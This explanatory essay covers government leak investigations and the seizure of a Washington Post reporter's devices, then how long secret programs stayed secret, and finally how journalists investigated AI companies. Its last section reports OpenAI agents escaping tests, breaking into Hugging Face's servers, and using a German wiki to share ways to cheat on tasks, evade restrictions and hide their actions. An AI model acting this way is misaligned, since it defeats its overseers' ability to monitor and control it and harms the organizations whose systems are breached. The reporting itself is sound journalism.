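Natanson covered the Trump administration's overhaul of the federal workforce. Early in 2025 she posted her Signal details on a Reddit forum where some 300,000 federal employees were discussing their jobs. Within eleven months she had about 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies, who had helped with over 200 articles that she wrote or co-wrote. On an ordinary day she received dozens of tips, and sometimes more than a hundred.

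In December she published an account of this work and how she protected her sources. Sources sent her pictures of their government IDs so she could verify them. She kept her notes, without names, on an encrypted drive and renamed each Signal chat after the person's agency. Johnson cited this account to show which devices she used and why they probably held evidence.

The government applied for a warrant on the evening of January 12. William Porter, a federal magistrate judge in Alexandria, Virginia, refused because the request was too broad and seemed designed to collect information about Natanson's sources. He rejected another version the next day. He signed a narrower warrant shortly before 10 p.m., after five hours of calls and meetings. It covered only records since October 1, 2025 that came from Perez-Lugones or related to him. Johnson had also asked for permission to unlock Natanson's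 devices by holding them up to her face or pressing her fingers to them.

Agents arrived at 6:05 the next morning. They took Natanson's phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a voice recorder and a Garmin exercise watch, and told her she was not the target. At about the same time, the government sent the *Post* a grand jury subpoena for substantially the same records. The warrant covered only a small part of the data on the devices, but the agents had to take all of it to get that part. Natanson said her sources went silent and she could no longer publish.

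In a court filing the next week, she said she had communicated with Perez-Lugones only by phone and Signal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she did not confirm that he was a source for the articles.

Emptywheel argues that the government did not need her devices, since it already had pictures of messages in which Perez-Lugones sent her photographs of classified documents. That seems right for the last article. The evidence for the earlier ones was less direct, because the messages had disappeared from his phone and prosecutors had to infer from printing records and matching text that he had sent her anything. Her copies might have filled that gap. But the subpoena to the *Post* asked for the same records, and the government refused the newspaper's offer to answer it in exchange for the return of the devices.

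### Who should open the files

The *Post* went to court on January 21, and Porter ordered the government not to look at anything until he ruled. He issued his decision on February 24 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

Porter first dealt with the government's failure to mention the Privacy Protection Act. The application did not cite it, and none of the government lawyers who spoke to him over two days, including senior officials in Washington, brought it up. He admitted he had not known about the act himself. He had never received an application to search a reporter, and the government had asked him for 46 warrants that week. But he expected prosecutors to tell him about a law that directly governed their request. If they had, he "may well have" refused the warrant and told them to use a subpoena.

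At a hearing on February 20, the prosecutor said he had thought the suspect exception applied. Porter found this explanation inadequate. Porter had learned only from news reports on the day of the search that Natanson was not the focus of the investigation. He wrote that the government could not call a reporter a suspect merely to collect evidence against someone else, because every leak inquiry would then cancel the act's protection. He accepted that it was still unsettled whether the Espionage Act applied to a journalist who received and published secrets.

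This may not have been the only such omission. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law* describes a lawsuit by the journalist Tim Burke over the government's search of months of emails, messages and files from his Google and Twitter accounts.

The government argued that the seizure did not restrain Natanson's speech, because no order stopped her from publishing a story the next day. Porter replied that the police in *Zurcher* had looked for a few photographs and left the newspaper with its files, while the FBI had taken all of Natanson's current stories, notes and contacts with sources. He found that this restrained her First Amendment rights, though he did not treat the case as purely one of prior restraint. His idea of restraint is broader than the one in the Pentagon Papers case, where judges had ordered newspapers not to print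 particular material. But a reporter who loses her notes and her sources' trust may be unable to publish even without such an order.

He would not return everything, because the devices might hold Top Secret information, so someone had to separate the few relevant records from the rest. The government proposed a filter team of officials outside the prosecution, who would read the files first and pass on only what the warrant covered. The *Post* wanted to sort the files itself or have the court do it.

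The government lost this argument partly because of its position on the plain-view doctrine, which lets agents use evidence of a different crime that they come across during a lawful search. At the hearing, Porter asked whether the government would give up that right if he let it review the devices, and it refused. The government could therefore have used any evidence against other sources that a filter team found while searching Natanson's chats for Perez-Lugones.

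Porter relied on a 2019 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland. In that case, agents had seized a Baltimore law firm's records, fewer than one percent of which were relevant, and the court told a magistrate judge to review them in place of a filter team. Porter wrote that letting the government search a reporter's files would leave its "fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse." He decided to conduct the review himself, then return to Natanson everything the warrant did not cover and give the government the rest. He left the return of the devices for later.

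### The government's objections

The government appealed to Anthony Trenga, a district judge in the same court, who upheld Porter's order on May 4 in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Prosecutors could raise the same objections the government raised here in any search of a reporter who holds secrets.

Prosecutors argued that reporters have no privilege in this situation, citing the Fourth Circuit's decision in the Sterling case, which had required James Risen to testify. Trenga answered that Risen's testimony was central to that prosecution, whereas Natanson was trying to protect files that had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones. He estimated that as few as a handful of documents were relevant and more than a thousand were not. He applied the three-part test for reporter's privilege that the Fourth Circuit had used in a civil case, and found that the government had no compelling interest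 in reading irrelevant files when a judge could find the relevant ones.

The government also argued that leaked secrets are contraband or the fruits of a crime, which the Privacy Protection Act does not protect. Trenga agreed that the act excludes such material. But the government conceded that the devices "almost certainly" held protected files too, and if a few leaked documents removed protection from everything stored with them, the act would protect very little. He concluded that it barred the government from searching the protected files on her devices. His reasoning on this point is hard to rebut, because a reporter's phone that holds one leaked report will usually hold years of other work.

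Prosecutors then argued, on separation of powers grounds, that a judge who searches files for evidence is doing police work, and that only the executive branch can decide what is classified. Trenga pointed out that Porter had taken no part in the house search, and that judges often handle classified documents.

The government's best objection was that a judge might return classified material without recognizing it. If Natanson had emailed her editor a few sentences from an unnamed source, for example, the judge might not realize they were classified or connect them to Perez-Lugones. Trenga answered that the government could supply confidential search terms. These would help find names and exact phrases but could miss a paraphrase, so a court's review may well return some secrets. The alternative was to let investigators read the messages of hundreds of people they had no grounds to suspect,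 and the government did not need those messages to convict Perez-Lugones.

Neither judge could undo the search's effect on Natanson's sources. They had stopped talking to her in January, before anyone had read any of the files and before the sources knew who would read them.

### Subpoenas issued and withdrawn

In the spring of 2026 the Justice Department turned to a more familiar method, subpoenaing Ellen Nakashima, a national security reporter at the *Post*, and reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury. The subpoenas became public in June only because the government had withdrawn them, according to the Associated Press report *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). Nakashima had covered the war with Iran and American strikes on boats in the Caribbean, but it was not clear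 which articles had interested the grand jury.

The government gave no reason for backing down, and Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, refused to discuss the decision because it was a grand jury matter. The newspapers had challenged the subpoenas in federal court, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ backtracks on exceedingly rare move against journalists* (2026), which relayed the *Post*'s own report. The timing suggests that officials did not want to defend the subpoenas in court, though they may have found what they needed elsewhere.

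On July 10, reporters at *The New York Times* also received subpoenas, over their coverage of Air Force One. The government dropped those too, on July 23.

Nobody goes to jail over a withdrawn subpoena, but it still costs a newspaper money and serves as a warning to its sources. Under *Branzburg*, the department would probably have won unless a judge found bad faith. By withdrawing, it avoided having to explain its motives to a judge. The law stayed the same, and the newspapers did not get a ruling they could use next time.

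The journalist Matthew Cole also received a subpoena, and a separate order sought LinkedIn's data on five journalists. A company has less reason to fight such an order than a reporter has to fight a subpoena, and journalists who do not know about the order cannot challenge it. LinkedIn's stored messages and lists of connections can also reveal contacts that a reporter never wrote down.

### Finding a source without the reporter

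Leak investigators usually start with the people who could have seen the document. Classified networks record who opens, searches for and prints each file. One article based on a widely read report may leave hundreds of suspects, but each further article from the same source narrows the list, because that person must have had access to all the reports.

In a made-up example, 1,000 people use a network, and each has a one in ten chance of opening any given report. About 100 people will have opened the first leaked report, about ten the first two, and about one the first three. The number expected to have opened all five leaked reports by chance is 1,000 × (1/10)⁵, or 0.01, so anyone who did open all five stands out.

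The method is weak because real readers do not choose reports at random. Twenty analysts who work on Venezuela might open the same five reports for their jobs, and investigators could not tell from the log which of them was the source. Investigators then look for other evidence, such as a printout or a phone call just before publication. In 2017 they found that six people had printed the report Reality Winner gave to *The Intercept*, but only Winner had been in email contact with the news site from her work computer.

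FBI agents arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor for the CIA, on October 23, 2026, and charged him under the Espionage Act with leaking to a reporter. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Between March and October, he allegedly opened five classified reports unrelated to his work as a systems developer. At least five of the reporter's articles contained matching information. Investigators didn't name her, but they quoted a fundraising post that matches one by Aída Chávez, who publishes the newsletter *Capital & Empire*.

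The agency had also recorded which websites its staff visited at work. No more than six people had opened the newsletter's page from Brinksman's building during those months. He was the only person investigators identified who had opened all five reports and all five articles. Phone records showed that he was in contact with the reporter, with whom he was romantically involved, around the times he viewed the reports. Investigators also found an email to a friend about helping a journalist he was dating start a foreign policy publication.

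None of this proves what Brinksman told her. He may have read the newsletter at work because his girlfriend wrote it. Investigators described only one shared document, a draft on which the two had exchanged edits, and they identified no classified information in it. But a jury may find it hard to believe that five reports unrelated to his job matched five of her articles by accident. Gosztola (2026) reported in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* that Trenga, the judge who had ruled for Natanson, rejected the government's attempt to keep Brinksman in jail before trial.

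Both Perez-Lugones and Brinksman worked with computer systems. Such staff often have wider access than the analysts who write the reports, so they can learn about many programs, though their jobs give them less reason to read about any of them.

Encryption gave Perez-Lugones little protection. Signal encrypts messages between phones so that even the company that runs the app cannot read them, but they remain readable on each phone until they are deleted. Printing records had already led agents to Perez-Lugones when he unlocked his phone for them, and a day's worth of messages gave them enough evidence. Even if a reporter refuses to name a source, as Risen did, the government may still work out who it was.

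### Reporters as witnesses

The department says it wants to punish officials who break their promises of secrecy, and that reporters sometimes hold the evidence. "Reporters are not our targets," Blanche said in June. He said his job was to make sure that people trusted with secrets did not share them with reporters, and he admitted that this created tension with the press.

That argument has some force in Perez-Lugones's case. If the charges are true, a technician decided for himself which secrets the public should read during a military campaign, and he kept classified papers in his lunch box. Johnson warned that more disclosures about the country concerned could do "exceptionally grave and irreparable harm." He added that foreign governments try to steal such material by hacking, so it was at risk on Natanson's devices even if she never published it. A reporter's laptop is less secure than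 a guarded room with no internet connection. But this reasoning would justify taking the devices of any reporter who receives a secret, whether or not the government needs them for a prosecution.

Officials announcing the indictment spoke of danger to American troops but named no specific harm from the five articles. Some of the articles told readers about a conflict before it became a war. A report that Venezuela was asking Russia and China for help bears directly on whether the United States should attack it. The November 11 article, about possible targets of an American attack, is harder to defend because a target list can help the other side prepare.

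The press's main complaint concerns the other sources on Natanson's phone. Most were civil servants who had told her about changes at their agencies and had asked for anonymity because they feared retribution. Their fear was reasonable, since the 2025 rules let the department pursue leaks of unclassified information. The *Post*'s lawyers argued that keeping the devices would "normalize censorship by search warrant." The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Trenga that the government's reading of the Privacy Protection Act would all but repeal it for journalists.

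The department has a strong interest in finding one contractor who may have broken the law, while the press is defending hundreds of people who probably did not. A subpoena for the contractor's messages would have served the department's interest with much less harm to the press's, which is why Congress preferred subpoenas in 1980. But it would have required the government to trust the *Post* to preserve and hand over evidence against its own source.

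### Badges and escorts at the Pentagon

The Pentagon tried to limit contact between reporters and its staff before any leak took place. In the fall of 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it asked reporters with building passes to sign an acknowledgment of new rules. Under the rules, reporters could lose their passes as security risks if they solicited information, even unclassified information, that officials had not approved for release. Nearly every major news organization refused to sign, including Fox News, where Hegseth used to work. On October 15, dozens of reporters turned in their passes and left the building.

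Losing a press pass is a much lighter penalty than prison, and the reporters kept covering the military from outside the Pentagon. But the rules treated ordinary questions as a threat, much as prosecutors in the AIPAC case had treated the lobbyists' questions as soliciting a crime. A reporter who asks a colonel why a program is late does not know in advance whether anyone has approved the answer.

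The Pentagon later required reporters to have an escort inside the building, and an appeals court kept that rule in force in July 2026. The rule makes unplanned conversations in the corridors much harder. In those conversations, an officer can warn a reporter about a mistake or suggest someone else to ask, without leaving a record of a call or message. The rule does not directly cut off access to any secret, because a press pass never let reporters into the secure rooms where people work on compartmented programs.

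## How long secret programs stayed secret, and what exposed them

The atomic bomb project stayed secret from the American public for about three years, until President Truman announced it. The NSA's warrantless wiretapping stayed secret for four years, and the CIA's operation against Iran for about seven. Far more people worked on the bomb than on the other two programs, so the number of people involved cannot alone explain how long a secret lasts. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula that estimates the chance of exposure mainly from that number. The formula fits these programs poorly because most people in a secret program know only a small part of it and many leaks do not lead to exposure.

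### Five programs compared

A Navy SEAL mission in North Korea in early 2019 stayed secret until September 2025, when Dave Philipps and Matthew Cole reported it in *The New York Times* after interviewing about two dozen people. The SEALs were supposed to plant a device to intercept the communications of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. When they met a small boat, they killed the people aboard, apparently civilians diving for shellfish, and left without planting the device.

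It is often hard to say how many people know a secret. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944 and about half a million in total by August 1945. Most did not know what they were making. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen people understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms.

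The count for the wiretapping program is better, because everyone who worked on it for the government needed a special clearance. A 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General shows that the agency cleared more than 190 people in the first thirty days and more than 500 by June 2002. The total reached 3,033 by January 2007, a year after the story broke.

| Program | People who knew | Time until first public disclosure | Route | What came out | What stayed hidden |
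|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 workers at the peak; perhaps 1,000 knew it involved atoms | About 3 years (1942 to August 1945) | Official announcement | The weapon, the factories and the general science | Design details; the extent of Soviet spying |
| NSA wiretapping | Between 500 and 3,000 | 4 years (October 2001 to December 2005) | Insiders | The NSA was listening to Americans without warrants | The legal opinions; most of the bulk collection of records |
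| NSA phone records | Some of the same people, plus phone company staff | 4½ years to a news report (May 2006); 11½ to documentary proof (June 2013) | Insiders, then a document | The NSA was collecting records of most Americans' calls | Until 2013, the court orders behind it |
| CIA operation against Iran | No reliable public count | About 7 years (late 1998 to January 2006) | Insider | The CIA had passed flawed weapon blueprints to Iran | The blueprints; what Iran did with them |
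| SEAL mission in North Korea | No reliable public count | 6½ years (early 2019 to September 2025) | Insiders | The mission failed and the SEALs killed civilians | Details that could affect later missions |

Every program in the table eventually became public, so the table cannot show how long a typical secret lasts. Insiders supplied the first full account in four of the five cases. Foreign governments exposed none of the five, though they sometimes expose secret programs, as the Soviet Union did in 1960 after it shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

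### Existence, wrongdoing and method

A disclosure can reveal that a program exists, that it is unlawful or failing, or how it works. People inside a program often know one of these things but not the others. Until May 2005, for example, the NSA cleared some people to know only that the wiretapping program existed, and others to know about its targets as well.

Neither clearance let them find out whether the program was legal. According to the NSA Inspector General, most of the agency's operations staff could not see the president's authorization. He could not read the Justice Department's legal opinion himself, and he found it "strange" that the agency had to run a program with obvious legal problems without knowing the legal theory behind it.

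But a source did not need to read the opinion to know that the NSA had stopped asking a court for warrants. Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who called the *Times*, did not have access to the program. He could not explain its full scope, according to *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* (2020), a history of the program on a specialist blog.

The press has been fairly good at finding out that a program exists and that something is wrong with it. It often learns both at once, because the problem is why the source is talking. The lack of warrants, the risk that the CIA had helped Iran and the deaths in North Korea were each newsworthy even to readers who knew nothing about the technology. The Manhattan Project was an exception, as two journalists revealed parts of it in 1944 but neither reported the danger to people living near the plants or the test site.

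Reporters have learned much less about how secret programs work. In December 2005 the *Times* said the NSA had monitored "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of people inside the United States. A month later Russell Tice, a former NSA employee, said the number could be in the millions. In 2007 the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, put it at 100 or fewer. The inspector general's draft, which Snowden leaked in 2013, listed 2,612 domestic phone numbers and 406 domestic email addresses that the agency had targeted over about five years. The *Times* had been roughly right, and Tice may have been counting people whose records the agency collected. But for more than seven years, readers had no way to tell which figure was right.

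The same draft showed that three companies could give the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. Reporters rarely get this kind of detail by interviewing sources at home. A source who objects to a program on legal grounds may not know it, a reporter may not be able to check it, and editors often leave it out.

The public usually gets technical information about secret programs from the government itself. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, officials released the Smyth Report six days after Hiroshima, with contents chosen to satisfy public curiosity without giving away atomic secrets. Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb is the main exception among the cases here, and he got parts of it wrong.

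Readers can usually judge whether a program is lawful without these details, but they may need them to judge whether it is failing. Risen's claim that the CIA might have helped Iran depends on how easily an Iranian scientist could have spotted the flaws in the blueprints. The CIA disputed the claim, and nobody outside the government could examine the blueprints to settle it.

### The phone records, reported twice

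In May 2006, USA Today's *NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (2006) reported that the NSA was secretly collecting the call records of tens of millions of people. The newspaper relied on people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and named three phone companies. President Bush would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to ABC News' *Government Monitoring About 200 Million Americans' Calls* (2006). Two of the companies denied taking part, and the newspaper later told readers that it could not establish that those two had handed over the records.

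The story got little lasting attention. Two weeks after it appeared, the secret surveillance court approved the collection under the Patriot Act, and the public did not learn of the approval.

Edward Snowden supplied the proof. In 2009, while working for the NSA in Japan, he read a short public report on the wiretapping program and saw that it mentioned "Other Intelligence Activities" without describing them. He looked for the classified version but could not find it, and later came across the inspector general's draft by accident. His memoir suggests that he found it before he left Japan in 2010, but he told an interviewer in 2019 that he found it in Hawaii in 2012. *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* gives the journalist Barton Gellman's explanation that a senior official had visited the Hawaii office and the network had made a temporary copy of the official's files, which Snowden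 could open as a systems administrator.

Snowden gave a large collection of documents to Gellman and to the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a secret court order that required part of Verizon to give the NSA, every day, records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Officials soon confirmed the program. On June 6, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* described PRISM, which collected the emails and other messages of foreign targets from American internet companies.

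The order made a lawsuit possible because any Verizon customer it covered could show that the agency had their records. The plaintiffs who challenged the wiretapping had lacked proof that it affected them. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the program.

*Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* argues that Snowden exaggerated what he had found. The NSA used the phone records to trace the contacts of suspected terrorists, and in 2006 its analysts looked at only about one in four million of them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the agency was watching every American, but it does not answer the legal objection that the NSA had collected everyone's records in the first place. Snowden also exposed much ordinary spying on foreign countries, and those disclosures are harder to defend than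 the release of the Verizon order.

The 2006 and 2013 stories described much the same collection. The 2013 story had more effect because it included a document that officials could not ignore and a court could use as evidence.

### A formula for leaks

Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, regardless of what the others do. Over *t* years, the expected number of leaks is *pNt*. If leaks occur independently, the chance that there will be none is exp(−*pNt*), so the chance of at least one is:

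1 − exp(−*pNt*)

The formula that Grimes (2016) published in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* is slightly different:

1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. For a small group this is almost the same as *pN*, but it cannot exceed 1, however large the group. As a result, the published formula, unlike the simple form, gives different answers depending on whether the user counts in years or weeks. Grimes calculated that if 714,000 drug company employees were hiding a cure for cancer, the chance of exposure would reach 95 percent after 3.17 years. If the same annual risk is divided into weeks, his formula gives about 55 weeks. Grimes switched to weeks in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

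To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees and six years of secrecy, which gave a *p* of 4.09 in a million per year. Tuskegee gave almost the same figure, but the FBI case gave 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest of the three because he wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even if their members were very good at keeping secrets.

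The paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) noted that some of the graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes had calculated the risk for the whole period using the number of people still alive at the end. His *Correction* (2016) added up the risk over time as that number changed. The results for a constant number of people stayed the same.

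### One thousand people and 125,000

With Grimes's *p*, the expected number of leaks when 1,000 people share a secret for three years is 0.00000409 × 1,000 × 3 = 0.012, and the chance of exposure is 1.2 percent by either formula. For 125,000 people over three years, the expected number is 1.53, and the chance of exposure is 78 percent by the simple formula and 70 percent by the published one.

The second example has the size and length of the Manhattan Project, which officials announced before any journalist had explained it to the public. The formula gives such a project a 22 to 30 percent chance of staying secret, so this one case does not refute it. But the result depends on who is counted, which is hard to decide. If only the thousand or so people who knew the work involved atoms count, the project was almost certain to stay secret. But people who quit still knew what they had seen, and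 about 20 percent of the construction workers at Hanford left each month. If everyone who had ever worked on the project counts, the average over three years might be around 250,000, and the chance of exposure rises to 95 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that the Army had 1,500 leak cases on the project, about a thousand times the 1.53 that the formula predicts. Grimes assumed that any leak from an insider would expose the secret, yet almost none of these reached the public. If an insider tells a cousin about uranium, for example, the cousin may not understand it or may have no one to tell.

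A secret can also reach one audience and not another. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials said they had stopped spies from getting any substantial information. Soviet agents were getting such information at the time, and the government did not declassify the page until 2014.

### Who counts, and who listens

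Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes counted everyone at the NSA, "from director down to janitor", as knowing about PRISM, when only hundreds of people or even tens might have known. If 3,000 people knew, *p* would be ten times higher, and 1,000 people keeping a secret for three years would face a 12 percent chance of exposure. With the FBI figure, the chance would be about 50 percent.

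Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a more basic objection. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. If most secrets last, his sample overstates how likely people are to leak. Grimes had already argued that his estimate of *p* was probably too low, because he had chosen such large values of *N*. The first error would make *p* too high and the second would make it too low, and no one has the data to say which is larger.

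A secret program can also be exposed by someone who was never cleared for it, since lawyers, technicians and system administrators may notice it anyway. Tamm was not on the list of people cleared for the wiretapping program, and Snowden found the report about it through a stray copy. Mark Klein, who said in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to its network, was a technician at the company.

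The assumption that people leak independently is also wrong, because the same events affect many of them at once. Several senior Justice Department officials, for example, shared legal doubts about the wiretapping. A second source may talk because a reporter already has the story from someone else. In other programs, nearly everyone believes in the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project's official history attributed the project's security largely to patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men" rather than to fear of punishment.

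Suppose that members of half of all programs never leak, and that members of the other half leak at twice Grimes's rate. The average leak rate, *p*, is unchanged, but the average chance that a program of 125,000 people is exposed within three years falls from 78 to 48 percent. Half the programs are never exposed, and the extra leaks in the other half don't make up for this, because one leak is enough to expose a program. A secret program's survival may therefore depend more on whether its members think it is right than on how many members it has.

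Fear of punishment also changes *p*, since printing logs and prison sentences presumably keep some people quiet. But it may make the leaks that still happen much larger. Snowden knew he would probably have to leave the country or go to prison, and he took a very large number of documents.

Finally, Grimes assumed that someone would listen when an insider spoke out. Hagen points out that Klein and two former NSA officials, Thomas Drake and William Binney, all spoke about the agency's surveillance before Snowden did, with little effect. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

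Editors may also delay a story. By Grimes's definition, the wiretapping secret failed when a source told Risen about it in 2004, but the *Times* held the story for more than a year. Offices of Inspectors General (2009) counted 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff before the story appeared, and none of the people briefed made the program public.

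## How reporters have investigated AI companies

AI companies protect their secrets mainly by contract. An engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI or Meta risks being fired, losing company shares and being sued, but usually doesn't risk prison, as government staff with security clearances do. A company that asked a judge to stop an article would face much the same presumption against prior restraint as the Nixon administration did in 1971. Reporters have therefore learned things about these companies that they rarely learn about secret programs. In 2026 they reported mainly on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' computers.

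### Fifteen thousand edits on a German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who ran the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were searching the internet for AI agents acting without authorization. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. Since May, the agents had been using the site to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they did. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

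The researchers gave their report to Reuters, whose September 4 story also ran as Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. The edits came at superhuman speed and dealt with technical questions like those companies use to test models. About half the agents chose names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can pick a username, and many companies rent Microsoft's servers, so the best clue was perhaps that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterward.

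Reuters added information that was not on the open web. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with another incident. In that incident, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look harder at such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said it could not respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report.

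Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the researchers had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. They risked little, while the insiders who spoke to Reuters risked their jobs. The story would have been much weaker with only one of these groups. OpenAI could have dismissed the researchers' attribution as guesswork, and readers could not have checked the insiders' anonymous account of an incident that nobody else had seen.

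Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had not followed human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. Reuters' sources said it learned weeks before the story, but Nolan writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the company reportedly knew for months.

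Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behavior from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Officials had already asked for this information. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two letters from August, with 51 signatures, about agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. European regulators had more power, since the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within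 15 days and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. *The New York Times* saw the messages and reported on them on September 29, 2026, in an article that also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees, who were not authorized to speak publicly, said OpenAI had added no safeguards. The company said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times'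 *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

After an accident, employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and executives may not remember them at all. Emails from months earlier largely settle whether employees gave warnings and how clear they were, but they do not show that better monitoring would have prevented the breach.

The *Financial Times* had published a similar story in April 2025. Eight people told the paper that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Readers could not tell who was right, because the testers had no documents to show and no accident had happened yet.

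On November 3, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning executives and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people. AsiaOne ran the report as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one did not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

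OpenAI had started some of the repairs before the Reuters story. One source said that in August an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the company announced a security project with outside researchers on November 2, the day before Reuters published. A company that knows a story is coming may announce its repairs first, but the August move suggests that the Hugging Face breach had already changed executives' minds.

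The repairs will probably also make OpenAI harder to report on. Employees who can see a project can notice when something is wrong with it and confirm a reporter's account. OpenAI is now restricting access to sensitive work, for good reasons, so fewer employees will be able to do either.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In April 2025, the reporter Jeff Horwitz wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* about hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. In some of them, the chatbots talked about sex with users who said they were minors. Meta called the tests contrived.

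By August, Horwitz was at Reuters and had an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which let the chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the story appeared.

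Reuters obtained a document containing rules that Meta's own lawyers had approved. Meta therefore could not claim that a reporter had provoked its product into misbehaving, as a company can when a reporter tests the product. It changed the rules before the article came out. Reuters did not reveal who had supplied the document.

### Where the information comes from

These investigations used several channels, and reporters have others:

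| Channel | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | The people who said OpenAI knew about the wiki | They know what is happening now | They can lose their jobs, and readers cannot check anonymous accounts |
| Former staff | Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 | They can speak under their own names | Their knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements still bind them |
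| Internal documents | Meta's chatbot rules | The company can hardly deny what it wrote | One document may not reflect what staff actually did |
| Lawsuits and court exhibits | The authors' suit against Anthropic | Companies must hand over files, and witnesses testify under oath | They cover only the dispute, often years later, and judges may seal trade secrets |
| Securities filings | The risks a company describes when it sells shares to the public | False statements can lead to lawsuits | The company chooses the wording, and most private companies file little |
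| Company safety reports | OpenAI's report on its Astra model | They contain test results nobody else has | The company decides what to include |
| Outside evaluators | METR's report on the Hugging Face breach | They have the technical skill to check a company's claims | The company controls how long they get and what they see |
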